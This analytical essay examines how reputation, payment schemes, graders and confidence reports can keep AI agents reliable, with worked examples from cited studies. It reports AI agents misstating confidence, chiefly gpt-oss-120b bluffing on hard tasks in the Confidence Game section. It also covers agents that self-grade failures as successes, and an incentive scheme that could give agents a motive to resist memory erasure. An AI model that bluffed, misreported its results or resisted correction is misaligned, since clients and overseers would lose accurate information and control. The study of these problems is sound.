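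Copies of an agent can serve many clients at once. Zhang and colleagues' model of repeated work allows for this and treats computing cost as the main limit on the number of jobs. One client's departure may then matter little to the provider. But if the provider has to use the same settings for everyone, a few careful clients can protect the rest. Suppose it has 100 clients like the one in the example. Cutting the budget for one window would gain it 10,000, but if ten clients review their results, it would lose about 10,750 in expected future business, so it should keep the full budget. If it can choose settings for each client, it can cut the budget for the 90 who don't check.

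An update can replace the agent overnight and make much of the old record out of date. But the provider still has the same future business to lose, so the client's threat to leave remains effective. The client should therefore apply its threshold to the provider's service as a whole, even when it starts a new record for each version.

The threat of dismissal affects the provider, because the model has no income to lose. Mentioning future dealings can still influence a model, as it did in the contract simulation by Sajja and colleagues, but those models had instructions to maximise their own gains, which ordinary agents usually don't have.

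### Making an agent's own future depend on its results

Su proposes that personal agents with an account, a memory and a work history should themselves have something to lose. Software called PAIR would use an agent's verified results to set its next computing budget, tools and permissions. It would release some computing credits only after the agent had stayed through a minimum number of reviews. It would also score the continuity of the agent's identity from 0 to 1, and this score would fall to zero if the client erased the agent's memory and started again.

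Su argues that this continuity has the same effect as patience in a repeated contract. An agent whose future resources depend on its present identity has more reason to put in effort now. Su claims only that an agent could behave as if it valued the future, not that agents have feelings about their survival.

The mathematical case for this scheme understates how patient the agent must be. Su considers a rule under which one verified failure ends all future bonuses, and derives a minimum value for δ, the weight the agent gives to the next period. Suppose the bonus is 5 per success, full effort costs 3.5 and succeeds 90% of the time, and low effort costs 2.5 and succeeds 80% of the time. Su's formula gives a minimum δ of 0.33, but the proof assumes that low effort always ends the bonuses and full effort never does. If any failure ends them, including an unlucky one, the minimum rises to 0.91.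 It would be better to judge the agent over a review window, which tolerates some bad luck.

To measure whether an agent responds, Su defines an incentive elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in return / percentage change in the incentive

The return is the value of the successful tasks divided by the cost of the resources used. The experimenter changes one incentive while holding the others fixed. Su also defines a motivation half-life, which measures how quickly the effect of an incentive wears off.

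Many of the proposed incentives are also resources, so a non-zero elasticity doesn't prove that the agent responded to an incentive. Extra thinking time or memory may improve an agent's results even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives. A cleaner experiment would give two copies of an agent the same budget, memory and tools for the current task, make only one copy's future memory and permissions depend on its results, and tell that copy about the arrangement. Any difference in success would then come from the incentive.

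Su's experiment with real models didn't include such a test. The evidence for the full scheme comes from simulated workloads of 3,000 tasks, where it raised the return from 7.09 to 16.67 and cut the share of claimed successes that were false from 33% to 12%. But Su programmed the simulated agent to respond to incentives, and to respond more strongly the longer it had served, so the simulation can't show whether a real agent would do the same.

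If the scheme succeeds, it may also create a new problem, because an agent that works harder in order to keep its memory would have a reason to resist a client who wants to erase that memory. Su acknowledges that the design must limit the agent's motive to preserve itself.

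## When does a shared reputation keep AI agents reliable?

When one client drops a provider after a bad review window, the provider loses one customer. If clients share their results, the provider can also lose business from people it has never served. Sharing helps clients learn faster too. A client can learn little from ten results, but 500 clients who share ten each have 5,000 to learn from.

Pooling clients' reviews suits AI agents because copies of one model are equally good. Clients who use the same model version with the same settings and software are all dealing with the same agent, whereas a review of one plumber is weak evidence about the firm's other plumbers.

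Zhang and colleagues define reputation as the updated belief about an agent's type (its abilities), given its history. They write this belief as the probability distribution f(θ | H), where θ is the type and H is the history. The history can include past results, client reviews, benchmark scores and certificates.

Two agents with the same score can have very different reputations. An agent that succeeded at 9 of 10 tasks and one that succeeded at 4,500 of 5,000 both have a 90% success rate. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the true success rate runs from 59% to 98% for the first agent and from 89% to 91% for the second. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) call a reputation's score its level and the amount of evidence behind the score its maturity. They assume that a high score attracts more work when a long record supports it.

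Even a very long shared record can't fully predict how an agent will do for a particular client. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks overall, but its success rate varies between clients with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, even after adjusting for task difficulty. For a new client, the shared record is worth about as much as 35 results from that client, no matter how many other clients contribute to it. If the agent succeeds at 7 of the new client's first ten tasks, combining those results with the shared record gives an estimated success rate of about 86% for that client.

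A shared average can also hide cheating aimed at one client. If a provider serves 100 clients with 100 tasks each and cuts the computing budget for one of them, that client's success rate might fall from 90% to 80%. The shared rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, a third of its standard error, so each client still needs its own count of successes.

### AI customers who keep going back

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested whether AI consumers punish sellers who cheat them. In each market, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four expert sellers and four consumers. Every round, each consumer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the experts knew which. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost $6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth $10 to the consumer.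 In the unregulated markets, an expert could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, much as a provider might secretly use a cheaper model.

Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds in each of two conditions. In the reputation condition, the experts kept the same labels throughout, so a consumer could recognise an expert that had failed it. In the other condition, the labels changed every round. Consumers never saw each other's results, so the experiment shows how AI consumers use their own records but doesn't test a shared record.

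Reputation did little to make the experts honest. Those told to maximise their own gain planned to undertreat almost every big problem, whether or not consumers could recognise the experts. Experts without such instructions also undertreated often, but about 6 percentage points less when consumers could recognise them. Telling experts to care only about fairness had a much larger effect, and they rarely undertreated anyone. However, these experts gave needless expensive treatment for small problems about 22 percentage points more often when consumers could recognise them.

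Erlei and Meub blame the consumers, who looked mainly at prices and kept returning to cheap experts despite losing money. The experiment was also a hard test for reputation because everyone knew which round was the last. An expert has no reason to protect its reputation in the final round. If consumers expect it to cheat then, it has no reason to protect its reputation in the round before either, and so on back to the first round.

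Reputation seems to have had larger effects on consumers' incomes, lowering them when experts were self-interested and raising them with default experts. With self-interested experts, consumers in each market earned a total of $55 with reputation and $160 without it. With default experts, they earned $184 with reputation and $103 without it.

Much of this difference in income may be luck. If all four consumers take part and every big problem goes untreated, a market should earn an average of $12 a round. The self-interested markets without reputation earned about $15, which suggests that their consumers happened to have more small problems than expected. In the default markets, total income was $5.50 a round higher with reputation, but the 6-point drop in undertreatment would explain only about $0.70 of this. The undertreatment rates are therefore better evidence than the incomes.

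### A job market with public scores

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market in which agents do have a public reputation for each type of task. After each job, the software gives the work a quality score y from 0 to 1 and updates two totals:

r = λ × old r + y

s = λ × old s + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + Wa)/(r + s + W)

Here a is the average for that type of task, which is also a newcomer's starting score, and W is the weight of that average. The forgetting factor λ reduces the influence of old results, which keeps the score current but prevents it from becoming precise. With the study's basic settings (λ = 0.85 and W = 1), the score of an agent that succeeds at 80% of pass-or-fail jobs would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, however long the agent had worked.

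In the main comparison, eight language models and two simple programs competed for jobs over 100 rounds. Clients gave reputation a weight of 60% and price 40%. In each round, an agent could either bid for work or train. GPT-OSS-120B won the most work, 15.0% of the market, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the clients' budgets. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average reputation but won 10.9% of the market. Across all ten competitors, the correlation between reputation and market share was only 0.23.

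Reputation also worked better alongside payment for quality. With flat fees, an agent gained from good work only through its future reputation. When Chiu and colleagues made payment depend on quality as well, the average benefit to clients, measured as utility, rose from 0.31 to 0.66. Lower payments for poor work may explain part of the gain. The experiment left out two of the main threats to a reputation system, because agents couldn't secretly cut their effort or fake reviews.

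A shared reputation can concentrate work among a few agents, because a copied agent can accept many jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. In simulations with 100 agents that acted at random, the coefficient was 0.70 with one type of task and 0.24 with 64 types. Separate reputations for different kinds of work therefore give clients more agents to switch to.

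### Why a good reputation wears out

In 2004 the economists Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved that, under fairly general conditions, noisy results eventually destroy a false reputation for unconditional honesty. If clients are almost certain that a provider always uses its full computing budget, they will blame a few extra failures on bad luck, so the provider can cut the budget at little risk. But if it keeps doing so, clients will eventually learn from its success rate that it doesn't always use the full budget.

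When a shared record is large, a drop in an agent's reliability can take a long time to show. Suppose an agent has succeeded at a steady 90% of 5,000 tasks. Its provider then cuts the agent's budget, and the agent succeeds at only 80 of the next 100. Its overall success rate falls to 89.8%. If clients count only the latest 500 results, the rate falls to 88%, which gives the provider more reason to keep up its effort.

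The proof concerns the very long run, so reputation may still keep a provider honest for years. It also assumes a provider that behaves well only when doing so benefits it. A provider that would never cut corners can keep its good reputation.

### What a provider loses by starting again

A provider may also throw its reputation away on purpose. Gatta and colleagues model a provider that can work honestly or cheat once, for example by keeping money that clients have entrusted to it, and then start again with a poor record or a new name. It stays honest as long as

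one-time gain < future income lost + cost of starting again + deposit forfeited

How much future income a provider loses by cheating depends on how easily it can replace its identity. Take a provider that earns $100 a month and values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's. If clients always recognise it and never return after it cheats, it loses 100/(1 − 0.95), or $2,000. If it can open a new account for $50 and return to full income after three months, it loses only 100 + 95 + 90 + 50, or about $335.

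In their numerical example, Gatta and colleagues assume that the provider earns 6% of the money it handles and could steal 70%. A provider earning $100 a month would therefore handle about $1,667 and could steal $1,167. That is less than the $2,000 it would lose with a lasting identity, but more than three times the $335 it would lose with a replaceable one.

A better reputation can make cheating more tempting because clients entrust the provider with more money. With the replaceable identity, each extra dollar the provider handles per month adds 70 cents to what it could steal but only 17 cents to the income it would lose. The $50 reset cost would deter cheating only if the provider handled less than about $95 a month.

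Even when a cheater can hardly rebuild its reputation, temptation can rise with success. Gatta and colleagues show that, without a deposit and when reputations change very slowly, this happens if

θ > f/(1 − β)

where θ is the share the provider could steal, f is its fee and β is the value of next month's income relative to this month's. With β = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.06/0.05, or 1.2, so a growing reputation makes the provider more honest. With β = 0.90 it is 0.6, which is below 0.7, so growth makes cheating more tempting.

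A deposit that the provider forfeits if it cheats can close the gap. In the example with the replaceable identity, a $900 deposit would be enough. But if tying up money costs 2.5% a month, the deposit would cost an honest provider $22.50 a month, more than a fifth of its income. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger deposit never increases an honest provider's effort and can reduce it, because the cost of the deposit makes future business less profitable, so the deposit should be no larger than necessary.

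The model leaves out luck by assuming that feedback exactly reflects the quality of the work. With real agents, an honest provider would sometimes lose its deposit by chance. Under the earlier rule of 17 or more failures in 100 tasks, an agent with a 90% success rate would lose a $900 deposit in 2.1% of windows, an average loss of about $19 per window. Deposits are therefore better suited to clear misconduct, such as theft, than to a disappointing success rate.

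### Why clients distrust newcomers

If agents can take new identities for free, clients have reason to be suspicious of newcomers. In Chiu and colleagues' formula, every newcomer starts with the average score, so any agent with a below-average score would gain by changing its name if the market allowed it. Starting newcomers with a lower score would prevent this but would also penalise honest newcomers.

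In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that this cost is hard to avoid. They studied a large population of players who meet at random, sometimes make mistakes and can change their names for free. The players can still cooperate if newcomers first accept poor treatment, and no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation. In the example of the provider that could steal $1,167, clients relying only on this method to deter theft would have to keep newcomers without income for about 16 months.

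As one alternative, Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee, which lets clients trust newcomers immediately but excludes some who can't afford it. They also considered a free identity that each person can get only once. This lets clients trust newcomers without excluding anyone who can't pay, but somebody has to make sure nobody gets a second identity. For AI agents, that means checking the person or company behind the agent, because creating another copy of the software is easy.

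### Whose reputation is it?

A shared record can belong to a model version, the provider that runs it, an operator that adds its own instructions and tools, or an account on a marketplace. Results for one model version are the best guide to its ability, but only in a similar set-up, because different software can change the same model's success rate by many percentage points. A record in the provider's name is less precise, but it remains useful after a model update and gives the provider a reputation to protect.

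Clients therefore need a new record for each version and a lasting record of the provider's broken promises and unannounced changes. Pooling their results lets them assess a new version much sooner. If 500 clients each report one result a day, they can estimate its success rate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points after one day. A single client with 20 tasks a day would need 25 days to reach the same precision.

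An account's record is the easiest to misuse, because a new owner can take it over. In 1999 the economist Steven Tadelis studied markets in which firms can sell their names without customers noticing. He found that good names can't end up only with good firms, because a good name would then be so valuable that weak firms would want to buy one too. However, being able to sell the name gives an owner who plans to leave the market a reason to keep it in good standing.

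### Reputation on a public registry

ERC-8004 is a large-scale attempt at shared reputation. It is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain together) and has been in use since January 2026. Its three registries hold agents' identities, client feedback and independent checks of the agents' work. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can review it.

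Each identity is a token that its owner can sell. The ledger shows the transfer, so a careful client can notice a change of owner, which customers in Tadelis's model cannot do. The owner can also keep the identity but change the file that describes the agent and its services. A good record may therefore come from software that the agent no longer uses.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all agent registrations and reviews on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. About 173,000 agents were registered, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and listed at least one service. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

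Many reviews also appeared to be coordinated. Xiong and colleagues flagged groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. Without these reviewers' feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no reviews. These figures may be too high, because unrelated customers whose accounts were funded by the same platform could look like a single reviewer with many identities. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews typically raised scores on Ethereum but lowered them on BNB Smart Chain.

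Faking a good score costs very little. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m out of 100, the number of perfect reviews needed to raise the average to a target t is

n(t − m)/(100 − t)

An agent with 20 reviews averaging 80 would need 20 perfect reviews to raise its average to 90. On Base, where a review typically costs $0.0027, those 20 would cost about five cents. Half of the agents that Xiong and colleagues analysed needed no more than one perfect review.

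Reviewers can do even more damage when a registry, like this one, accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, but a single score of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The median would barely change, so it is a safer summary. What the scores measure also matters, because some reviewers used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars.

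The standard's designers warn against simply averaging all reviews and expect other services to decide which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found no established system for doing this. The registry for independent checks might also help, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes it as not yet meaningfully populated.

The typical agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace on Base had received only $0.70, so little money was at stake. The study didn't measure whether false scores led anyone to lose money, but it does show that the number of reviews is a poor guide to how much evidence supports a reputation.

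### Fake and selective reviews

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a real payment or task. This would stop people from reviewing agents they have never used, but a provider could still hire its own agent through a second account and leave a perfect review, and it would get most of the money back. Proof of payment is more useful when the marketplace charges a fee that the provider can't recover, or when clients give more weight to reviewers they already trust.

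*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a version of the second approach. It represents trust between participants as a network in which every link has a limited capacity. Trust among fake accounts doesn't increase the total trust that honest participants extend to them. To gain more trust, an attacker would have to win over real participants, which is much harder than opening more accounts.

Genuine reviews can mislead too if clients review only some of their tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and clients report half of its failures but only a tenth of its successes. The reviews will then show a success rate of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 44%. If clients instead report 30% of successes and 10% of failures, perhaps because dissatisfied clients leave without a review, the reviews will show 92%. More reviews would reduce the random error in these figures but would not remove the bias.

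Marketplaces can avoid the bias in voluntary reviews by recording the outcome of every task, or by choosing tasks at random and following up until they have a result for nearly all of them. A hundred randomly chosen results would be a better guide to an agent's quality than thousands of voluntary reviews.

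## What if the reports of success or confidence are wrong?

A complete record of outcomes can still mislead clients if some of its verdicts are wrong. A grader will sometimes pass bad work and reject good work. Let s be the share of good results that it passes and f the share of bad results that it passes. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the grader will on average report a success rate of

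q = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a grader passes 98% of good results (s = 0.98) and 30% of bad ones (f = 0.30). If it passes 80 of 100 results, the estimated true success rate is (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.98 − 0.30) = 0.50/0.68, or about 73.5%. Dividing by 0.68 also magnifies the chance variation, widening the 95% margin from ±7.8 to ±11.5 percentage points.

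This grader inflates the scores of weak agents the most. An agent that always failed would score 30%, and one that always succeeded would score 98%. Two agents with true success rates of 60% and 80% would score about 71% and 84%, which shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to about 14.

The correction works only if s is larger than f, and it becomes very imprecise when they are close. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a grader can agree with experts most of the time and still have a small gap between s and f. If an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks, a grader that passes everything will agree with experts 90% of the time, even though its verdicts give no information about which tasks succeeded.

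### Checking the grader

A client rarely knows s and f, so it has to estimate them by asking experts to check some of the graded results. That adds uncertainty of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that evaluations with a model as grader typically report a single score with no interval, and it proposes intervals that allow for chance in both the graded results and the expert checks. If the grader judges M results and the experts separately check n₁ good results and n₀ bad ones, then approximately

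(standard error of θ)² = [q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Grading more results shrinks only the first term. Suppose experts check 200 randomly chosen results and find 147 good and 53 bad. The standard errors for the grader in the example are as follows.

| Results graded by the model | If s and f were known exactly | With s and f estimated from 200 expert checks |
|---|---|---|
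| 100 | 5.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |

The expert checks are more useful than the table suggests. If the client ignored the grader and just counted the experts' 147 successes in 200, the standard error would be 3.1 points, slightly smaller than with 1,000 graded results and the correction. Using both the expert checks and the grader's results is better. In this example, the grader's pass rate on the 200 checked results should be about 6.5 points higher than the experts'. The client can subtract that difference from the grader's pass rate on the other 1,000, which reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference.

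The amount to subtract has to be measured again if the agent's success rate changes, because how much the grader overstates success depends on how many bad results it grades. The correction with s and f can still be used at a different success rate, as long as the good results and the bad results each resemble the earlier ones.

That condition often fails when a client compares agents, because one agent's mistakes may be harder to spot than another's. Suppose two agents both succeed at 73.5% of tasks, but the grader passes 30% of the first agent's bad results and 40% of the second's. If the client corrects both scores using the grader's error rates for the first agent, the second will appear to succeed at 77.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of sharing one set of expert checks between models. Separate checks for each model avoid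 this problem, but the corrected scores can still be misleading if the checked results differ from those the agent produces later. Small sets of checks also make the corrected scores unstable.

A client that only wants to know whether an agent has changed has an easier task. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within the grader's blind spots. The formula only partly supports this. If s and f are constant, the measured change has the right direction, but its size is multiplied by s − f, so a true fall of 10 points would look like a fall of 6.8. A fixed alarm threshold should allow for this shrinkage.

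### When the answer key is wrong

Automated tests avoid a model's inconsistent judgement, but the people who write them can make mistakes. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. Some had wrong answers and others had ambiguous instructions. If those 24 tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score only 52%.

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents on the full set of tasks and on the 26 that remained after removing the faulty ones. Accuracy was significantly higher for all agents on the smaller set. Safety scores improved for almost all agents, and so did the match between stated confidence and results. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

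Consistency did not reliably improve. This is unsurprising because an agent that fails a task every time gets a high consistency score, even when it fails because of a faulty answer key. Consistent failure is therefore a reason to check the task as well as the agent.

A client that audits its own tasks should examine the tasks an agent passed as carefully as the ones it failed. If the client looks for faulty tasks only among those its preferred agent failed, every task it removes will raise that agent's score. Checking the tasks before seeing any agent's results is safer.

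### When an agent grades its own work

Asking an agent whether it succeeded is easy, but the mistake that made it fail can also make its answer wrong. For example, an agent that misreads "cancel the return flight" as "cancel the whole trip" will cancel both flights, check the result against its misreading and report success.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks. Half its failures come from misreading the request and half from slips, such as a mistyped date. When it grades itself, it passes 98% of its good results, catches 90% of the slips and misses all the misreadings, so it reports a success rate of 89%. A separate grader that passed the same share of good results but caught 90% of both kinds of failure would report 80%. Asking the agent to check three times would do little to correct its overestimate, because it would probably misread the request each time. A second copy of the same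 model may share the misreading, as the tests of paired agents suggest.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends comparing the state of the world after the task with what the client asked for. For the airline request, that means looking up both flights in the booking system. The check should also cover the client's rules and important side effects, because an agent can make the right booking after showing one customer another's details. This works best when the outcome leaves a record that the agent can't edit. No such record shows whether a report is well written or a summary is fair, so somebody still has to judge that.

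### When a person corrects the work

Many clients have staff check an agent's work and fix the errors before anyone uses it. The success rate of the finished work then depends on both the agent and the reviewer. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this effect masking. If the agent's raw success rate is a and the reviewer catches and fixes a share c of its errors, then

success rate after correction = a + (1 − a)c

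If an agent completes 66.7% of tasks correctly and a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is correct. If the agent's success rate then falls to 50%, the share of finished work that is correct falls only to 85%, so measuring the finished work shows a 5-point decline when the agent's own rate has fallen by about 17 points. If the reviewer also becomes more careful and fixes 80% of errors, the finished work stays 90% correct and its success rate shows no decline at all.

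Azevedo overstates how much correction inflates the system's apparent competence, putting it at 35% by dividing the corrected rate by the raw one (1.35 in this example). The agent's true success rate in the example is 80%, and the raw rate is only 66.7% because Azevedo's measure lets old evidence fade towards zero. With a plain count of recent results, correction would raise 80% to 94%, making the agent look 17.5% better than it is. The advice to judge the agent on its uncorrected work is sound either way.

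Counting the reviewer's corrections doesn't give the raw rate, because reviewers miss some errors. In the example with a raw rate of 66.7%, the reviewer would change 23.3% of the results and leave 76.7% alone. A client that treated every unchanged result as a success would put the agent's rate 10 points too high. The client can estimate how many errors the reviewer missed by saving the agent's original output and having a second person check a random sample of the results the reviewer accepted.

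The reviewer's diligence can also depend on the agent. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who choose how carefully to check an AI system's output, given what checking costs them. When the AI system does every task, the share of tasks that end well is

success rate = pₐ + (1 − pₐ) × φ × p_w

Here pₐ is the AI system's success rate, φ is the share of its errors that the worker detects, and p_w is the chance that the worker then does the task correctly. With the paper's default values of pₐ = 65% and p_w = 75%, a worker who detects 80% of errors brings the final rate to 86%. Suppose the AI system improves to 75%, and the worker, who now finds fewer mistakes, checks less carefully and detects only 30% of errors. The final rate falls to about 81%, so someone who saw only the finished work would conclude that the AI system had got worse.

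Huang and colleagues show that workers can check an AI system's output too little even if they act rationally and judge the system's ability correctly. This is because a worker does all the work of checking but bears only part of the harm from a mistake. Their model also predicts that a small difference in a worker's checking ability can abruptly turn careful review into none at all. These results come from a model of workers, so a client should measure how many errors its own reviewers catch, for example by adding known errors to the work they review.

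### When nobody knows the right answer

All these corrections need at least a few results that somebody can label with certainty, and some work produces none. For example, if an agent redesigns a sign-up page to attract more customers, the client can only run an experiment to compare how many visitors sign up with each version. The experiment may leave it unclear whether the change helped.

A model used as a grader helps little here, because the client has no true answers to measure its error rates against. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) estimates directly from the experiments what share of an agent's decisions were right. For each decision, the method keeps two running measures of evidence, one that the decision was right and one that it was wrong. Both are built from e-values, the same kind of evidence as the bets that let a client check a record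 at any time.

For the sign-up page, each step compares a visitor who saw the new version with one who saw the old. With suitable settings, the client multiplies the evidence in favour of the change by 1.44 if only the new version's visitor signs up, by 0.64 if only the old version's visitor does, and by 0.96 if both or neither do.

The client can then calculate an upper limit on the share of right decisions without identifying them. In a simple version, e measures the evidence that a decision was wrong, and it averages at most 1 if the decision was right. Each decision counts as 2 − e, or as zero if e is above 2. Suppose an agent made ten decisions, and e is 1 for seven of them, 0.5 for one and above 2 for two. The total is 7 + 1.5 + 0 = 8.5 out of 10, so the estimated upper limit is 85%. A similar calculation using the evidence in favour of each decision gives a lower limit.

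These limits are valid on average over many repetitions, and Cho and colleagues provide separate confidence intervals for a single series of decisions. The method lets an agent choose each change after seeing how the last one did, and lets the client stop at any time. However, inconclusive experiments leave the limits far apart. If every e stays near 1, the upper limit stays near 100%, and if the evidence in favour is equally weak, the lower limit stays near zero. The client then needs larger experiments.

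### Can the client trust the agent's confidence?

An agent can also report how likely it is to have succeeded, which would help the client choose what to check. Such reports need two separate qualities. Calibration means stated confidence matches success rates, so the agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks on which it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination means the agent states higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

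Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping tasks with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. They measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

An agent that succeeds at 80% of tasks and always claims 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for successes and failures. An agent that claims 99% on every task that succeeds and 95% on every task that fails is badly calibrated, but a client that knows this pattern could catch every failure by checking any task with a stated confidence below 99%. A client with a good record of past claims and outcomes can correct poor calibration by replacing each stated confidence with the success rate that has followed it, but this doesn't fix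 poor discrimination.

The Princeton results are therefore less encouraging than the gains in calibration alone suggest. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agents rated their confidence only after finishing a task, so the scores measure how well that confidence helps a client decide which results to check. A client that wants to decide beforehand whether to delegate a task would need a separate test.

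### Why an agent might overstate its confidence

Poor calibration may be an honest mistake, but an agent can also have a reason to exaggerate. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study this motive in a game with two rounds. In each round, the client needs a task done that is worth 1 to it. Doing the task itself costs 0.5 and always works, while delegating costs a fee of 0.1 and may fail. A round goes like this:

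1. The agent learns whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one).
2. It tells the client that its chance is either 85% or 15%.
3. The client delegates and pays the fee, or does the task itself and pays nothing.
4. If the client delegated, it sees whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise it learns nothing about how the agent would have done.
5. The client updates its beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability and takes them into the next round.

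Delegation is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 60%, so a client that knew the true chance would delegate only the easy tasks. Some agents in the game always tell the truth, while the others act strategically to earn as much in fees as possible.

Honest reporting by every agent can't be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing behaviour. If the client believed that every agent told the truth, it would attribute any failure after a report of 85% to bad luck, since honest agents fail 15% of such tasks. A strategic agent would then gain by claiming 85% on a hard task, because it would collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed.

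In the last round, a strategic agent has no future to protect, so it always claims high confidence if that will earn the fee. In the first round, its choice depends on how much trust it has. If the client would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would cost it the client's trust, it weighs the fee now against the fee later. Let δ be the weight it gives to the first round and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the second. Since a bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, always bluffing pays when

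δ > 0.85(1 − δ)

which means a δ above about 0.46. Below that, the agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. A better reputation can therefore make the agent's reports less truthful.

The agent might also claim low confidence on an easy task to stop the client from seeing a possible failure. In equilibrium, this happens only if the client thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

### How a real model played

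Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's place. They gave it the rules and its true chance of success, and told it that it was a strategic agent of high ability. They tested 100 combinations of the client's beliefs and the weight on the first round, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks in each. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones.

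How reliable a report of 85% is then depends on how many of the agent's tasks are hard. If four in five tasks are easy, the agent will succeed at about 76% of the tasks on which it claims 85%, and the client should still delegate. If four in five are hard, it will succeed at only about 36% of them, and the client would do better to work alone. These figures assume that a less able agent bluffs as often as a more able one, but in a smaller test with a different prompt, the less able agent bluffed 11 percentage points less.

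Arghal and colleagues measured the harm from this behaviour by comparing clients' payoffs with those they would get from honest agents. A client that took the model's reports at face value lost 68% of the gains from delegation. Of this loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, so even a client that knew exactly how the model bluffed would still lose nearly half of the gains. If all agents were strategic, a trusting client would be better off without them unless at least 64% were highly able.

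The figures of 56% and 68% are specific to this set-up. With other prompts, bluffing ranged up to 86% and the loss up to 85%. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. The model also had explicit instructions to maximise its fees, which most agents don't have. Arghal and colleagues reply that training on users' feedback can produce manipulative behaviour without any such instruction, but this experiment doesn't test this.

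A second experiment used real mathematics questions and had the model judge its own chances of being right. When asked plainly, the model had an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers also shrank, from 28.5 points to 13.9. When the model stated a confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time if asked plainly, but 74% of the time in the game.

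### Would a different payment make the agent honest?

The agent in the game earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Paying by result isn't enough to prevent bluffing if an attempt costs the agent nothing. With a bonus of 0.2 for each success, a hard task still earns an average of 0.03, so the agent still gains by bluffing. If each attempt costs the provider 0.05, the hard task loses an average of 0.02 and the reason to bluff disappears. Raising the bonus to 0.4 would make bluffing profitable again. A client that raises the bonus to encourage effort can therefore also encourage the provider to claim tasks it will probably fail.

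A charge for failure works better. If the agent receives 0.10 for a success and pays 0.15 for a failure, it gains on average only when its chance of success is above 60%. On average, it earns about 0.06 on an easy task and loses about 0.11 on a hard one, so it has no reason to bluff in a single round. Many clients can't fine a provider, though they may be able to hold back a deposit.

Another option is to pay for accurate confidence with a proper scoring rule, under which an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. One example is the Brier score from the Princeton study, with a penalty of (c − y)² for a stated confidence c and a result y (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). If the true chance of success is p, the expected penalty is

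p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second part of the expected penalty is zero only if the agent reports its true chance of success. An agent that claims 85% on a task with a 15% chance of success adds 0.49 to its expected penalty. If the client pays the fee of 0.1 minus a fifth of the penalty, the agent loses about 0.02 on average when it makes that false claim on a hard task, and earns about 0.07 when it reports honestly on an easy one.

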